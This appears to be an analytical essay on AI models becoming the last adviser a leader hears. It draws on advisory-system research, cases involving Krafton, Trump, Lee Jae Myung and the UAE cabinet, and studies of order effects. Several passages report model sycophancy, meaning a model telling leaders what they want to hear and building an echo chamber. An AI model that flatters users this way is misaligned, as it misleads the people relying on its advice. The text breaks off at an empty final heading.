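# Designing Advisory Systems for Leaders When an AI Model Is Always the Last Voice Heard

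## How leaders are advised, and what it means to speak last

An advisory system is the set of people, papers, meetings and rules through which advice reaches a leader. Every president, prime minister and chief executive has one, though most inherit it and then adapt it to their habits. Political scientists have studied these systems closely since the 1970s, mainly in the White House, because they think how a leader takes advice can change what the leader decides. Large language models are a new kind of adviser, one a leader can consult alone, at any hour, after every human adviser has gone home. The model is then the last voice, meaning the source a leader hears after all others and before deciding, with no one left to answer it. If that became routine, influence that used to be spread over many people might become concentrated in one model.

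### From the question to the decision

Even a simple question can involve more than a dozen advisers. Hennessey, a former director of the White House's National Economic Council, gives an invented example in which the Senate's Democratic leader offers to double a $200 billion infrastructure plan and pay for the increase with a fuel tax of about ten cents a gallon, and the president wants to know how to respond. The Treasury should be consulted because of the tax, and Transportation because of the roads. Environment, Interior, Energy, Commerce, Agriculture and Labor each have a reasonable case for being included too. So do the budget director, the chief economist, and the White House aides who count votes in Congress and handle the press. Hennessey counts at least twelve senior advisers and at most nineteen, and guesses that about fifteen would take part in practice.

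The council's director turns fifteen opinions into something a president can use by coordinating the departments, producing an option paper and running the meetings. The paper typically sets out the possible courses of action, the case for and against each, and who favours which. The president hears the arguments, often in one large meeting, and may then hold what Hennessey calls a smaller follow-on discussion with a few people. The interval between hearing this formal advice and acting on it can last minutes or weeks.

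Hennessey also thinks that relying on one trusted person fails. That person will either overrate their own part of the problem or have to ask the same dozen colleagues, and then they face the same difficulty the leader did. Although a language model may seem to solve this because it can answer questions about the tax, the roads and the Senate votes with equal fluency, it has no department to run and gets no calls from truckers or farmers, and Hennessey values the crowd of advisers partly for those contacts.

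Haney (2005), in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, traces the standard classification of how leaders organize their advisers to Richard Johnson's 1974 book on managing the White House. Alexander George, the political scientist who developed a system of managed debate called multiple advocacy, later applied the classification to foreign policy. In a hierarchical arrangement, which Johnson called "formalistic", advice moves up through fixed channels, and a senior aide condenses it before the president sees it. Eisenhower's White House is the usual example. In a competitive arrangement, the leader gives several advisers overlapping jobs and lets them compete, as Franklin Roosevelt liked to do. In a collegial arrangement, the advisers work as a team on the whole problem, with the leader among them.

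Each type tends to give the last word to someone different. In a hierarchy it is likely to be the senior aide, and in a competitive system whoever sees the leader last. A collegial leader may hear the final argument from the whole group, along with the objections to it. Haney found in his own work on crises that real presidents mix the types. He also cites research by William Newmann showing that presidents take advice from fewer people as an administration ages, which leaves fewer people to contradict whoever speaks last.

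Advisers appear to influence what leaders decide. One respectable view is that they have little influence, because leaders pick people who agree with them and shut out those who don't, as Lyndon Johnson shut his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of deliberations on Vietnam in 1965. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) tested that view against records of 2,685 foreign-policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers coded the decisions by hand and used machine learning to estimate from biographies how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was. They found that hawks gave hawkish counsel, and that conflictual choices grew more likely as hawks came to dominate a discussion, even after accounting for the president's own disposition.

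This evidence is observational, comes from one country during one long rivalry, and omits unrecorded conversations. Still, it makes the view that leaders decide everything themselves hard to maintain. A later review, Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, links the amount of influence to how centralised the decision process is and how leaders select their advisers. A leader who decides alone with a model they chose is at the extreme of centralisation.

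### Three senses of speaking last

An adviser can speak last in time, by making the closing remarks of a meeting while the others are still there to object. An adviser can also speak last in private, by talking to the leader alone after the meeting, when those who disagree can't reply because they haven't heard what was said. Finally, an adviser can speak last by right, if the leader has promised them the closing word on every important matter.

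Joe Biden has described giving Barack Obama his final advice in private. In remarks carried by Delaware Public Media (2015), he recalled the meeting at which Obama's advisers discussed the raid on Osama bin Laden. Biden suggested one more drone pass to confirm the target. Then, walking upstairs with Obama, he told him to go ahead but follow his own instincts. Biden said he never gave his final view on difficult issues until the two of them were alone, because a public position that the president then rejected would have damaged their relationship. His reason is understandable, but waiting until they were alone also meant that the rest of the cabinet could not test his real opinion.

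Modern American vice presidents, above all, have claimed the right to speak last. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Regular Joe' plays a key White House role*, from April 2009, credits Walter Mondale, Jimmy Carter's vice president, with making the job that of a general adviser. By then, the phrase about being the last guy in the room was already associated with Biden. When he named Kamala Harris as his running mate, Biden (2020), in *Remarks by Vice President Joe Biden Introducing Kamala Harris*, said he had told Obama that he wanted to be "the last person in the room" before the most important decisions, and that he now asked Harris to be "the last voice in the room". According to Good Morning America (2020), the speech as delivered also invited her to challenge his assumptions. In a joint interview that Good Morning America transcribed, Biden instead said that Obama had made the request.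 In both accounts, the right is a personal promise that has no legal force and that the president can disregard at any time.

On CNN's *State of the Union* (2021), Dana Bash asked Harris whether she had been the last person in the room for the decision to leave Afghanistan, and Harris said yes. She added that the decision always rested with the president, and she would not discuss their private conversations.

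The episode establishes that Harris held the position of last adviser, but not how much influence it gave her. Stars and Stripes (2024) took her role as a sign that her ability, or willingness, to change Biden's course was limited. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, rebutting a Republican claim that she had been the architect of the withdrawal, counted three references to her in 3,288 pages of interview transcripts. That count is weak evidence, because interviews with other officials are a poor place to look for a conversation between two people. An aide quoted by Fox News, in *Putin went into Ukraine when he saw 'incompetence' in Afghanistan*, said that Harris had strongly supported the decision, but declined to discuss her "private counsel". If she agreed with Biden, there was no disagreement that could reveal her influence.

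Harris's remark about who decides points to the difference between speaking last and deciding. The leader can listen to the last voice and still do the opposite. The last voice also has no veto, which is the power to stop a choice the leader has made, as a parliament can by refusing to fund it. A gatekeeper, often a chief of staff, controls which people and papers reach the leader, and so mostly acts earlier in the process. An official who runs the meetings and then stays to talk privately with the leader is both gatekeeper and last voice, and has a lot of influence without any formal power to decide.

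An AI model can be the last adviser a leader consults, and the last one consulted in private, without anyone promising it that role. A human adviser who has spoken last can lose that position when the next visitor arrives, but the model is still available after that visitor leaves.

### Kennedy and the model

*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026) asks what would have followed if John F. Kennedy, after hearing his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, could have asked a "bespoke superintelligent agent" to assess the courses of action. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, imagines a single interface for the president with specialised agents behind it, divided either by department (State, Defense, Treasury) or by task, such as legal analysis or attacking a plan to find its weaknesses. He expects presidents to adopt a system like this because chief executives and presidents'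 own subordinates already use AI, and a president without it would fall behind both. He assumes that it would add to human advice rather than replace it.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is unusually well documented, so one can see where such a model would have fitted. *Thirteen Days* (1969), the memoir by Robert Kennedy, who was attorney general and the president's brother, describes how the advisers split into groups, wrote rival plans, criticized each other's and then revised their own. The president stayed away from many of these sessions. Robert Kennedy observed that even strong men tend to recommend what they think a president wants to hear.

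On Saturday 20 October, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that his advisers disagreed and had therefore drafted alternatives, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962). Kennedy received one paper for a blockade and another for an air strike, and he listened to their supporters argue until ten past five. He announced the blockade on television at seven on Monday evening, about fifty hours later.

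Robert Kennedy writes of "one final meeting" in that interval, on Sunday morning, with General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the air strike. Sweeney favoured attacking. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) record him as certain that the strike would be "successful", though unlikely to destroy every known missile. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said it would destroy at best 90 percent of them. These were probably no more than 60 percent of the missiles on the island, so the best case was roughly 54 percent of the total. The president then asked his brother and John McCone, the director of the CIA, for their opinions. Both advised against a surprise attack, as McCone (1962) confirms in *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*.

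Sweeney's late appearance had an effect because of the information he gave, which counted against his own recommendation. Robert Kennedy says that the president had chosen the blockade on Saturday and that Sweeney removed a lingering doubt. McNamara, writing decades later in Time, recalled that he knew what the president would decide only when Sweeney admitted that one, two or five missiles might survive. The University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* says that by 21 October the president had decided against a surprise attack, which fits either account.

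He was not really the last voice, either. According to McCone's memorandum, the group was due to reconvene at 2:30 that afternoon with more people, and a CIA document collection lists another McCone memorandum from the same day, of a discussion with "the President Alone". So even here, the president received private advice outside the group meetings, and there is a record of it because McCone wrote it down.

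If John Kennedy had consulted DiNapoli's model on Sunday night instead, most of this advisory process would have disappeared. Taylor would not have been there to qualify the estimate, and nobody would have turned to the attorney general. DiNapoli worries that a model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell users what they already believe or would like to hear, could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Kennedy dealt with the human form of that problem by leaving the room, which a president who is typing the question cannot do. DiNapoli notes that the Presidential Records Act might require the government to keep some of the exchange. That record would help historians, but it would not give McNamara a chance to object before Monday's broadcast.

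### The argument in five premises

The worry can be set out as an argument, and it is worth doing so because its parts call for quite different evidence.

1. Leaders consult an AI model after their human advisers have finished.
2. Advice that a leader hears last, and that nobody answers, counts for more than the same advice would have counted earlier.
3. Advice from AI models moves decisions, including the decisions of experienced people.
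4. The model's advice has a systematic lean: where the evidence allows more than one answer, its recommendations tilt in a consistent direction.
5. The existing checks on advisers do not reach a private consultation.

The conclusion is that influence over decisions gathers in one source.

Some of these premises matter more than others. The argument depends on the third, because the timing of advice is irrelevant if the advice persuades nobody. The second mostly amplifies the effect, since a persuasive model would still have some influence if order made no difference. If the first is false, and leaders mostly use AI in the morning and hand the output to their staff, then the model is one more contributor whose work others can criticize. A model without the lean described in the fourth could still gain influence, but its errors would scatter, too high in one decision and too low in the next.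 A lean pushes many decisions the same way, and an outsider looking at any one of them would probably notice nothing odd. Governments can do most about the fifth. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders already design their decision processes to regulate advisers' influence, and in principle they could do the same here.

In an invented example, a prime minister must choose how many days of reserve gas the country should buy before winter. Buying too little risks rationing in a cold February, while buying too much ties up money that hospitals could use. The energy adviser thinks 100 days is right and defends the figure in a meeting with the finance ministry. Late that evening, after the adviser has gone home, the prime minister asks an AI model the same question and gets the answer 80.

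The model's figure of 80 days may be right, and the adviser may be too cautious, as people who get blamed for shortages often are. The prime minister may stay at 100, drop to 80, or settle halfway at 90. But suppose the 80 depends on a pipeline that closed for repairs last week. The adviser knows about the repairs and could have said so in one sentence, but the order goes out before the adviser is back at work.

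## How leaders have used AI advice so far

The argument's first premise is that leaders consult an AI model after their human advisers have finished. Checking this requires knowing not only that a leader uses ChatGPT, but also what they asked, who had already advised them, and whether anyone could reply before the decision. Private conversations rarely leave such a record. The fullest record so far comes from a video game company and exists because of a lawsuit.

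### Between one adviser and the next

Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in October 2021. It paid $500 million up front and promised up to $250 million more as an earn-out, a payment that depends on how well the business does after the sale. The studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, kept control of operations, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. By May 2025 the studio was close to releasing Subnautica 2, the sequel to its best-known game. Krafton's finance team forecast that the release would trigger an earn-out of $191.8 million, about twice what the company thought the studio was worth.

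*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the Delaware decision in the resulting case, reconstructs what Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, did next. He consulted people first, and by the end of May he had brought in Maria Park, the head of corporate development, and the company's legal department. Park told him that the game was not in bad shape, which could matter if the dispute went to court. On 2 June she warned him that Krafton would probably still owe the earn-out even if it fired the executives for cause, and that firing them risked a lawsuit.

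Kim then asked ChatGPT and got much the same answer, that the earn-out would be "difficult to cancel". He complained about this to Park and asked her to contact the lawyers and call him. Moments later she sent him the clause that gave the studio's leaders operational control.

Kim kept asking ChatGPT for advice, and at its suggestion he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earn-out or else take over the studio. When he asked how Krafton should proceed if there was no deal, ChatGPT produced a strategy that included locking down the studio's publishing rights on Steam (the main online shop for PC games), telling fans that Krafton was protecting quality, and collecting material for a legal defence. Kim shared it with Richard Yoon, his head of strategy and operations, and Will found that Krafton carried out most of it over the following month. When talks with Gill stalled,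 Yoon wrote to Kim on 27 June that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Krafton fired all three executives on 1 July. In March 2026 Will ruled that Krafton had no cause to fire them, restored Gill as chief executive and extended the period in which the studio could earn the payment.

ChatGPT entered this decision after Park had given Kim an unwelcome answer, which fits the premise, but it was not the last voice. Park responded to ChatGPT's first answer almost at once, Krafton's lawyers wrote to the founders on 10 June, and Yoon made the last recorded recommendation before the dismissals. Yoon had seen the strategy and could have objected, but he ended up recommending the takeover, which shows that people given the chance to reply will not necessarily use it well.

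ChatGPT's advice seems to have changed mainly because Kim changed his question. He had apparently asked first whether Krafton could get out of paying, and ChatGPT's answer, like Park's, was that this would be hard. When he asked how to proceed without a deal, he got a plan. The ruling doesn't support the simpler account in *AI as executive advisor*, Engelland's article for Thomson Reuters, that Kim bypassed his legal team and found an AI that gave him the answer he wanted. The lawyers were involved both before and after he consulted ChatGPT, and its first answer was one he didn't want.

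ChatGPT's influence is harder to judge. Kim was considering dismissals before he consulted it, and Yoon circulated a draft announcement to fans on 4 June after a discussion with Kim, so parts of the plan may have had more than one author. Kim also admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation of 2 June. The answers Will quotes are ones Kim had passed on to colleagues.

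### Weeks before the decision

Donald Trump's best-known use of AI came earlier in the process. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile, reports that when Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and legacy. He also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled Grok answering that Maduro was repressive and deeply unpopular, and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. American forces seized Maduro the following month. Officials recalled that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reprints the passage.

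A forecast that people will celebrate the seizure of another country's president is not a recommendation to go ahead, because public reaction is only one consideration in that decision. The consultation wasn't fully private, since Musk and at least one official were in the room. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs. The raid would have needed a good deal of planning, so military and intelligence staff presumably advised him beforehand, but the passage doesn't mention what they told him or when. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an AFP report, states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation.

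The account of Grok's answer also comes from one unnamed official. Bot Mutiny points out in *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) that TIME printed no response from the White House, Musk or xAI.

Even the forecast's apparent success is hard to judge. TIME wrote that celebrations broke out in the streets. A letter from House Judiciary Democrats (2026), which demands that the White House preserve its chatbot exchanges, refers instead to celebrations by exiled Venezuelans in the United States, who are a poor guide to opinion in Caracas. The forecast was also easy, and a specialist on Latin America would probably have made it too. But Trump was impressed, and a leader who likes a chatbot's answer in December may well ask a chatbot again when a decision is hours away.

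Trump has said almost nothing about how he uses AI. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) reports that he confirmed using it when reporters asked him aboard Air Force One in September 2026. When they pressed him on how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

### After the decision

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung had already decided that the heads of the Prosecution Service and the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency should attend Cabinet meetings when he published an AI model's answer on the question. Heads of investigative bodies did not customarily attend, and critics feared that attending would compromise the independence of an agency that might have to investigate the government. The agency's first chief attended on 20 October 2026, and the opposition objected.

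The next day Lee posted a message on X headed "I asked Gemini", referring to Google's AI model. According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the answer was that excluding the two chiefs would contradict the Government Organization Act, which places their agencies under the president's authority.

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. Na Kyung-won, a legislator from the People Power Party, got the answer that presidential supervision could threaten the investigators' neutrality. She accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question". Her party colleague Kim Jae-won asked whether the chiefs' attendance might damage public trust in the fairness of investigations. Gemini answered that attendance alone would be enough to raise doubts about their independence, according to the Korean news report *이재명 대통령 'AI 답변' 논란에...오늘 청와대가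 밝힌 입장* (김, 2026).

These answers are compatible. Lee addressed who has legal authority over the agencies, while Kim Jae-won addressed how the public would see the arrangement, and a practice can be lawful and still look bad. Na's complaint amounts to a charge of sycophancy, which may be right, but the wording of the question is not the only possible cause. Han cites two researchers, Danaé Metaxa and Alex Engler, who observe that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. To separate the two causes, someone would need the full text of both questions and would have to ask Gemini each one many times.

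Lee's office insisted that he had only checked facts about the law. 김 reports that Lee had already stated his position during a live broadcast of the Cabinet meeting on 13 October, and Yi notes that he had been calling for the chiefs to attend since January. Neither account names anyone else he consulted on the legal point. If the office is right, Gemini could not have been the last voice Lee heard before deciding, because he had already decided. He was using it to defend his decision in public, where his opponents responded within a day.

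Publication did not make clear which words were Gemini's, either. *李대통령 "중수청장 국무회의 배석불가는 억지"…AI답변 공개* (임, 2026) attributed to the model a phrase dismissing the objection as unconstitutional and unreasonable. The president's office later said the phrase was Lee's own judgment and that his post had not copied the answer wholesale. An official reading the post would have struggled to know whether to argue with the model or the president.

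### At the table

In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council and the boards of all federal bodies and government companies. Its tasks include giving technical advice and analysing the councils' decisions in real time, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes the system as an advisory member of these boards.

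Neither office describes a meeting, so it is unclear whether the system produces output unprompted or only when a minister asks a question, whether everyone present sees the same output, and whether it appears before or after the ministers speak. Real-time analysis could mean a cost estimate on a shared screen during a debate, or a verdict at the end. A verdict at the end would make the system the last voice in the meeting, even though the ministers would still be there to object.

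*Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported the launch of a Cabinet AI adviser in September 2026. According to TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making*, the adviser is meant to support decisions and speed up the study and implementation of projects. It is unclear whether this is the system promised for January or a second one.

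The same month, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, which governs the emirate rather than the federation, held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, software that can carry out multi-step tasks by itself. The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reports that AI tools "shaped discussion" of public programmes, and that the crown prince approved the expansion of a nurseries project. This is the closest thing to an account of such a system at work in a meeting, but "shaped discussion" could describe software that prepared a briefing or software that changed the outcome.

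When a leader consults a model during a meeting rather than privately, the others present can point out what its answer missed. If the prime minister in the gas example had done this, the energy adviser could have mentioned the closed pipeline. Forwarding an answer can provide some of this benefit, as it did when Kim told Park what ChatGPT had written and she sent back the contract. But Kim chose which answers to forward and to whom, while a minister in the meeting would hear the answer without relying on the leader to share it.

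The advantage is smaller if ministers hesitate to contradict a system that the prime minister himself introduced. A formal seat also does not stop him from asking a model the same question again after the ministers have gone home.

### How often the model speaks last

None of these cases is a confirmed example of an AI model being the last voice a leader heard before deciding. At Krafton, human advisers gave advice both before and after the model. Lee published Gemini's answer after he had taken his position. Trump's conversation with Grok took place weeks before the raid, and nobody has established whether he asked it anything later. The Emirati system might speak last in some meetings, but the official descriptions don't include the speaking order.

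In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. This is probably the closest a head of government has come to describing a process in which an AI model is the last voice heard. It suggests that he sometimes consulted a model after hearing from people. But the remark doesn't show whether he then took the answer back to his staff, so we can't tell whether the model was the last voice he heard.

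Other politicians describe using AI to learn about a subject, which belongs at the start of a decision. Han mentions Tommy Tuberville, an American senator who consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects such as Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. There is more assertion than evidence about company executives. Engelland writes that most of them still use AI to draft emails or summarise meetings, while some quietly consult it on decisions involving millions of dollars. He gives no figures for either group, and his employer sells an AI assistant to lawyers.

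Finding no case in which a model's advice was the last a leader heard is weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because of how these cases became public. Kim forwarded ChatGPT's answers, Trump had an official in the room, Lee posted on X, and the Emirati government issued press releases. In each case other people knew about the consultation, which makes it less likely that the model's advice came last and went unanswered. A minister who asks a model late at night, decides, and tells nobody would leave no such record. These records may also become rarer. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a note on the Krafton ruling by the law firm Sidley, warns that executives' prompts may become evidence in court, and some readers will take that as a reason to keep fewer of them.

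The cases support a weaker version of the premise. Leaders consult AI models about important decisions, and at least one chief executive did so right after a human adviser told him something he didn't want to hear. Any estimate of how often leaders consult a model last would be a guess.

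## Whether advice heard last counts for more

The argument's second premise is that advice counts for more when a leader hears it last and nobody answers it. Psychologists have studied the order of arguments for decades, usually by giving people both sides of a case and swapping which comes first. People are sometimes swayed more by the side they hear last (a recency effect) and sometimes by the side they hear first (a primacy effect). Whether the premise holds for a leader who consults an AI model last depends on which conditions produce each effect and how closely the consultation matches them.

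### A week between the two sides

In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell published an experiment that used the transcript of a real lawsuit for damages. They rearranged it into two blocks, one with everything that favoured the plaintiff and one with everything that favoured the defendant. Everyone got both blocks, some back to back and others a week apart. Some gave their opinion straight after the second block, while others waited another week.

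When people heard the two blocks a week apart and gave their opinion right after the second, the side they heard last gained. When they heard both blocks in one sitting and gave their opinion a week later, the side they heard first gained. The other two schedules gave neither side a clear advantage.

Miller and Campbell also tested what people remembered, and memory did not account for the changes in opinion. Forgetting had seemed a plausible explanation because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so after a week's gap they have forgotten much of the early block but still remember the late one well.

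Suppose the cabinet argues about the gas reserve on a Monday, and the prime minister consults an AI model the following Sunday and signs the order that night. This is the schedule that favoured the side heard last. If the prime minister instead consults the AI straight after Monday's meeting and signs a week later, any advantage should go to the human advisers, who spoke first. Hennessey estimates that the interval between advice and action runs from minutes to weeks, so both schedules are possible. Rereading the option paper before signing would also remind the prime minister of the earlier arguments, which should weaken a recency effect.

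### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed the standard account of order effects in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a belief somewhere between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) and revises it as each piece of evidence arrives. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, set out the version for judging whether a single claim is true. Bad news cuts the belief in proportion to its current size, and good news raises it in proportion to the room left above it:

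- after good news, new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)
- after bad news, new belief = old belief − strength × old belief

Suppose a prime minister's belief that 80 days of gas is enough starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast of a mild winter supports the claim with strength 0.4, and news of a closed pipeline counts against it with the same strength. If the forecast comes first, the belief rises to 0.7, and the pipeline news then lowers it by 40 percent, to 0.42. If the pipeline news comes first, the belief falls to 0.3, and the forecast then adds 40 percent of the remaining 0.7, raising it to 0.58. The same two facts leave the prime minister leaning against the claim when the pipeline news comes last and towards it when the forecast does.

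When the two items conflict, the gap between the two endings equals the product of their strengths (here 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16), wherever the belief began. Two items of strength 0.1 would produce a gap of only 0.01. If both items point the same way, there is no gap, because the formula gives the same result in either order. So an AI model that merely agrees with the energy adviser should gain nothing from speaking last.

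The full model's predictions also depend on whether people revise their view after every item or wait until they have heard everything. A master's thesis on auditors, *The Role of Priming in Alleviating Bias Within Auditor Judgement*, lists most of these predictions, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) gives the prediction for evidence that all points the same way.

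| Evidence and way of judging | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Short, conflicting series; a judgment after each item | Recency |
| Short, conflicting, complex series; one judgment at the end | Recency |
| Short, conflicting, simple series; one judgment at the end | Primacy |
| Short series pointing one way; a judgment after each item | Neither |
| Long series, roughly 17 items or more | Primacy |

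The prediction for long series assumes that people tire and stop taking in new evidence properly. Hennessey's infrastructure question would bring in about fifteen advisers, many with more than one argument, so by the end the president might be too tired for the last item to have any advantage. But a president who sleeps and consults an AI the next morning may be starting a new, short series. These conditions don't specify where one series ends and the next begins.

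### Auditors, judges and air defence officers

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on ministers or chief executives. The closest substitutes are professionals who weigh conflicting evidence for a living, especially auditors, who judge, for example, whether a company is likely to survive the next year.

Auditors do show recency effects. In *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, 57 auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable facts about a company's internal controls and revised their opinion after each one. The facts they read last had more influence. The thesis on auditors cites work by Asare in which order also affected the formal opinion auditors chose to issue, so the effect can influence decisions as well as private beliefs. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) supported another prediction of the formula, that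 recency is stronger when the conflicting items are further apart in value.

The evidence that expertise protects people is mixed. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) found that audit experience reduced the effect, but in the 1993 experiments it persisted even after training. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), people practised classifying planes as hostile or commercial from their route and identification signal, with feedback, but remained sensitive to order. The most worrying result is from *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2025), in which Wojciechowski, White and colleagues gave summaries of real criminal cases to judges, prosecutors, attorneys and lay people. Guilt ratings were higher when the incriminating evidence came last, and no professional group was less affected than the lay people.

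A recent pair of experiments challenges Hogarth and Einhorn's model. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence about a suspected murder. Among those who gave a judgment after every piece, the average probability of guilt was 67 percent when the prosecution came last and 48 percent when the defence did. Among those who judged only after each complete set, order made no significant difference. In a task this complex, the model predicts that later evidence will count for more in both groups.

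In a follow-up, Qiao and Lagnado had 93 people judge the opening set piece by piece and the closing set as a whole. The recency effect was again not significant, with averages of 61 percent when the prosecution came last and 55 percent when the defence did. The reported statistics are compatible with a true difference of up to about 15 points, but coming last was apparently not enough to produce the large gap in the original experiment.

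A leader who talks with an AI model in the evening may face the opposite combination of these conditions, hearing the advisers together and forming an overall view, then reconsidering it with each of the AI's replies. Neither experiment tested that combination. If later evidence has an advantage because people judge it piece by piece, a long chat should sway the leader more than a one-page answer containing the same arguments.

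Forming a view after the meeting could matter too. Wojciechowski and colleagues found that people reacted more extremely to the second half of a case if they had already given an opinion on the first half, which pointed the other way. But they also describe experiments by Yearsley and Pothos in which frequent intermediate judgments made people less likely to abandon their initial belief. So a prime minister who tells the cabinet "probably 100 days" before going upstairs might be easier or harder to persuade afterwards.

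### When the last argument backfires

In Hogarth and Einhorn's formula, a weak argument in favour of something still raises belief in it slightly. Barnett and colleagues found a case where a weak argument lowered belief. Contestants each showed a judge one stick from a hidden set, and one contestant earned a reward for persuading the judge that the sticks averaged more than five inches. A six-inch stick is mild evidence for that. But in the study's original sample, judges who expected the contestant to show the longest stick available reasoned that a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it, and their average rating fell to 37.5 on a scale where 50 was neutral.

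McKenzie, Lee and Chen studied a similar effect in people who had heard both sides of a dispute (*When negative evidence increases confidence*, 2002). Their revision of the model gives each argument a minimum acceptable strength, which depends on what the person has already heard. An argument below that minimum counts against the side making it.

General Sweeney's briefing to Kennedy fits this pattern fairly well. Kennedy could expect him to make the best case for an air strike, so his admission that some missiles might survive was especially damaging. This effect may be weaker when the adviser is an AI model. A leader who regards the model as neutral has no reason to assume that it presented the strongest argument available, and so no reason to take a weak argument as a sign that there are no better ones.

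Adelman's study of Patriot air defence officers, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, describes a different limit on the recency effect. Experienced officers drew different conclusions from the same information depending on its order, but they gave more weight to the latest information only when they could not explain it away. When they could, the earlier information counted for more. A prime minister who knows that the AI hasn't seen this week's pipeline reports can easily explain away its answer of 80 days, which is harder for one who assumes that it has read everything.

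Later information sometimes deserves more weight because it is newer. *“Order Effects” Revisited* separated the date of the evidence from the order in which auditors read it, and found that the recency effect fell significantly when the two differed. The auditors were apparently willing to put events back in sequence once they could see the dates. The date of the AI's answer would not help a leader do this, since an answer written tonight may rest on facts from last month.

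### How much of any advice gets through

Research on advice taking uses a simpler set-up. A person makes an estimate, hears an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the distance the person moved as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A prime minister who starts at 100 days, hears 80 and settles on 90 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero. An AI that confirms the prime minister's 100 days might make the decision much firmer, but this measure would not capture the effect.

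People generally give their own opinion too much weight even when they receive good advice, a tendency psychologists call egocentric discounting. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites experiments in which the best advice moved numerical estimates by almost half, average advice by about 30 percent, and bad advice by about 10 percent. It also reports that people discount advice from algorithms less than advice from individuals. In a study by Pálfi and colleagues, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), general practitioners gave AI assessments of cancer risk an average weight of about 0.54.

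Discounting limits the last voice's influence more than it seems. Suppose the prime minister's initial hunch is 60 days, the energy adviser says 100, the AI says 80, and the prime minister gives each piece of advice a weight of 0.3. The prime minister's estimate goes from 60 to 72 to 74.4 if the AI is last, and from 60 to 66 to 76.2 if the adviser is last. The order changes the final figure by less than two days, and both results are closer to the AI's 80 than to the adviser's 100 mainly because the hunch was low.

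The gap equals the weight squared times the difference between the two recommendations. If the weight rises from 0.3 to the doctors' 0.54, the gap more than triples, to almost six days. Order therefore has the most effect on leaders who follow advice closely and hardly any on stubborn ones.

This arithmetic assumes that the last adviser gets the same weight however many people spoke before. A careful leader who heard sixteen equally good advisers would instead give each about one-sixteenth of the weight, regardless of order. People may not be that careful. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites research by Schreiner and colleagues in which people judging a sequence often gave the latest outcome the most weight. That research concerned outcomes rather than advice, and experiments that vary the order of several advisers while keeping their advice the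 same appear to be scarce.

Research on multiple advisers has focused on disagreement instead. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes evidence that conflict between advisers can improve decisions by reducing blind trust in any one of them. A leader who has just watched two ministers argue may therefore be warier of the AI's answer, or may welcome it as a way to settle the argument. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out that most of these experiments treat advisers as passive. But real advisers may change what they recommend if they expect an AI to speak after them.

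### Last, unanswered, private and repeatable

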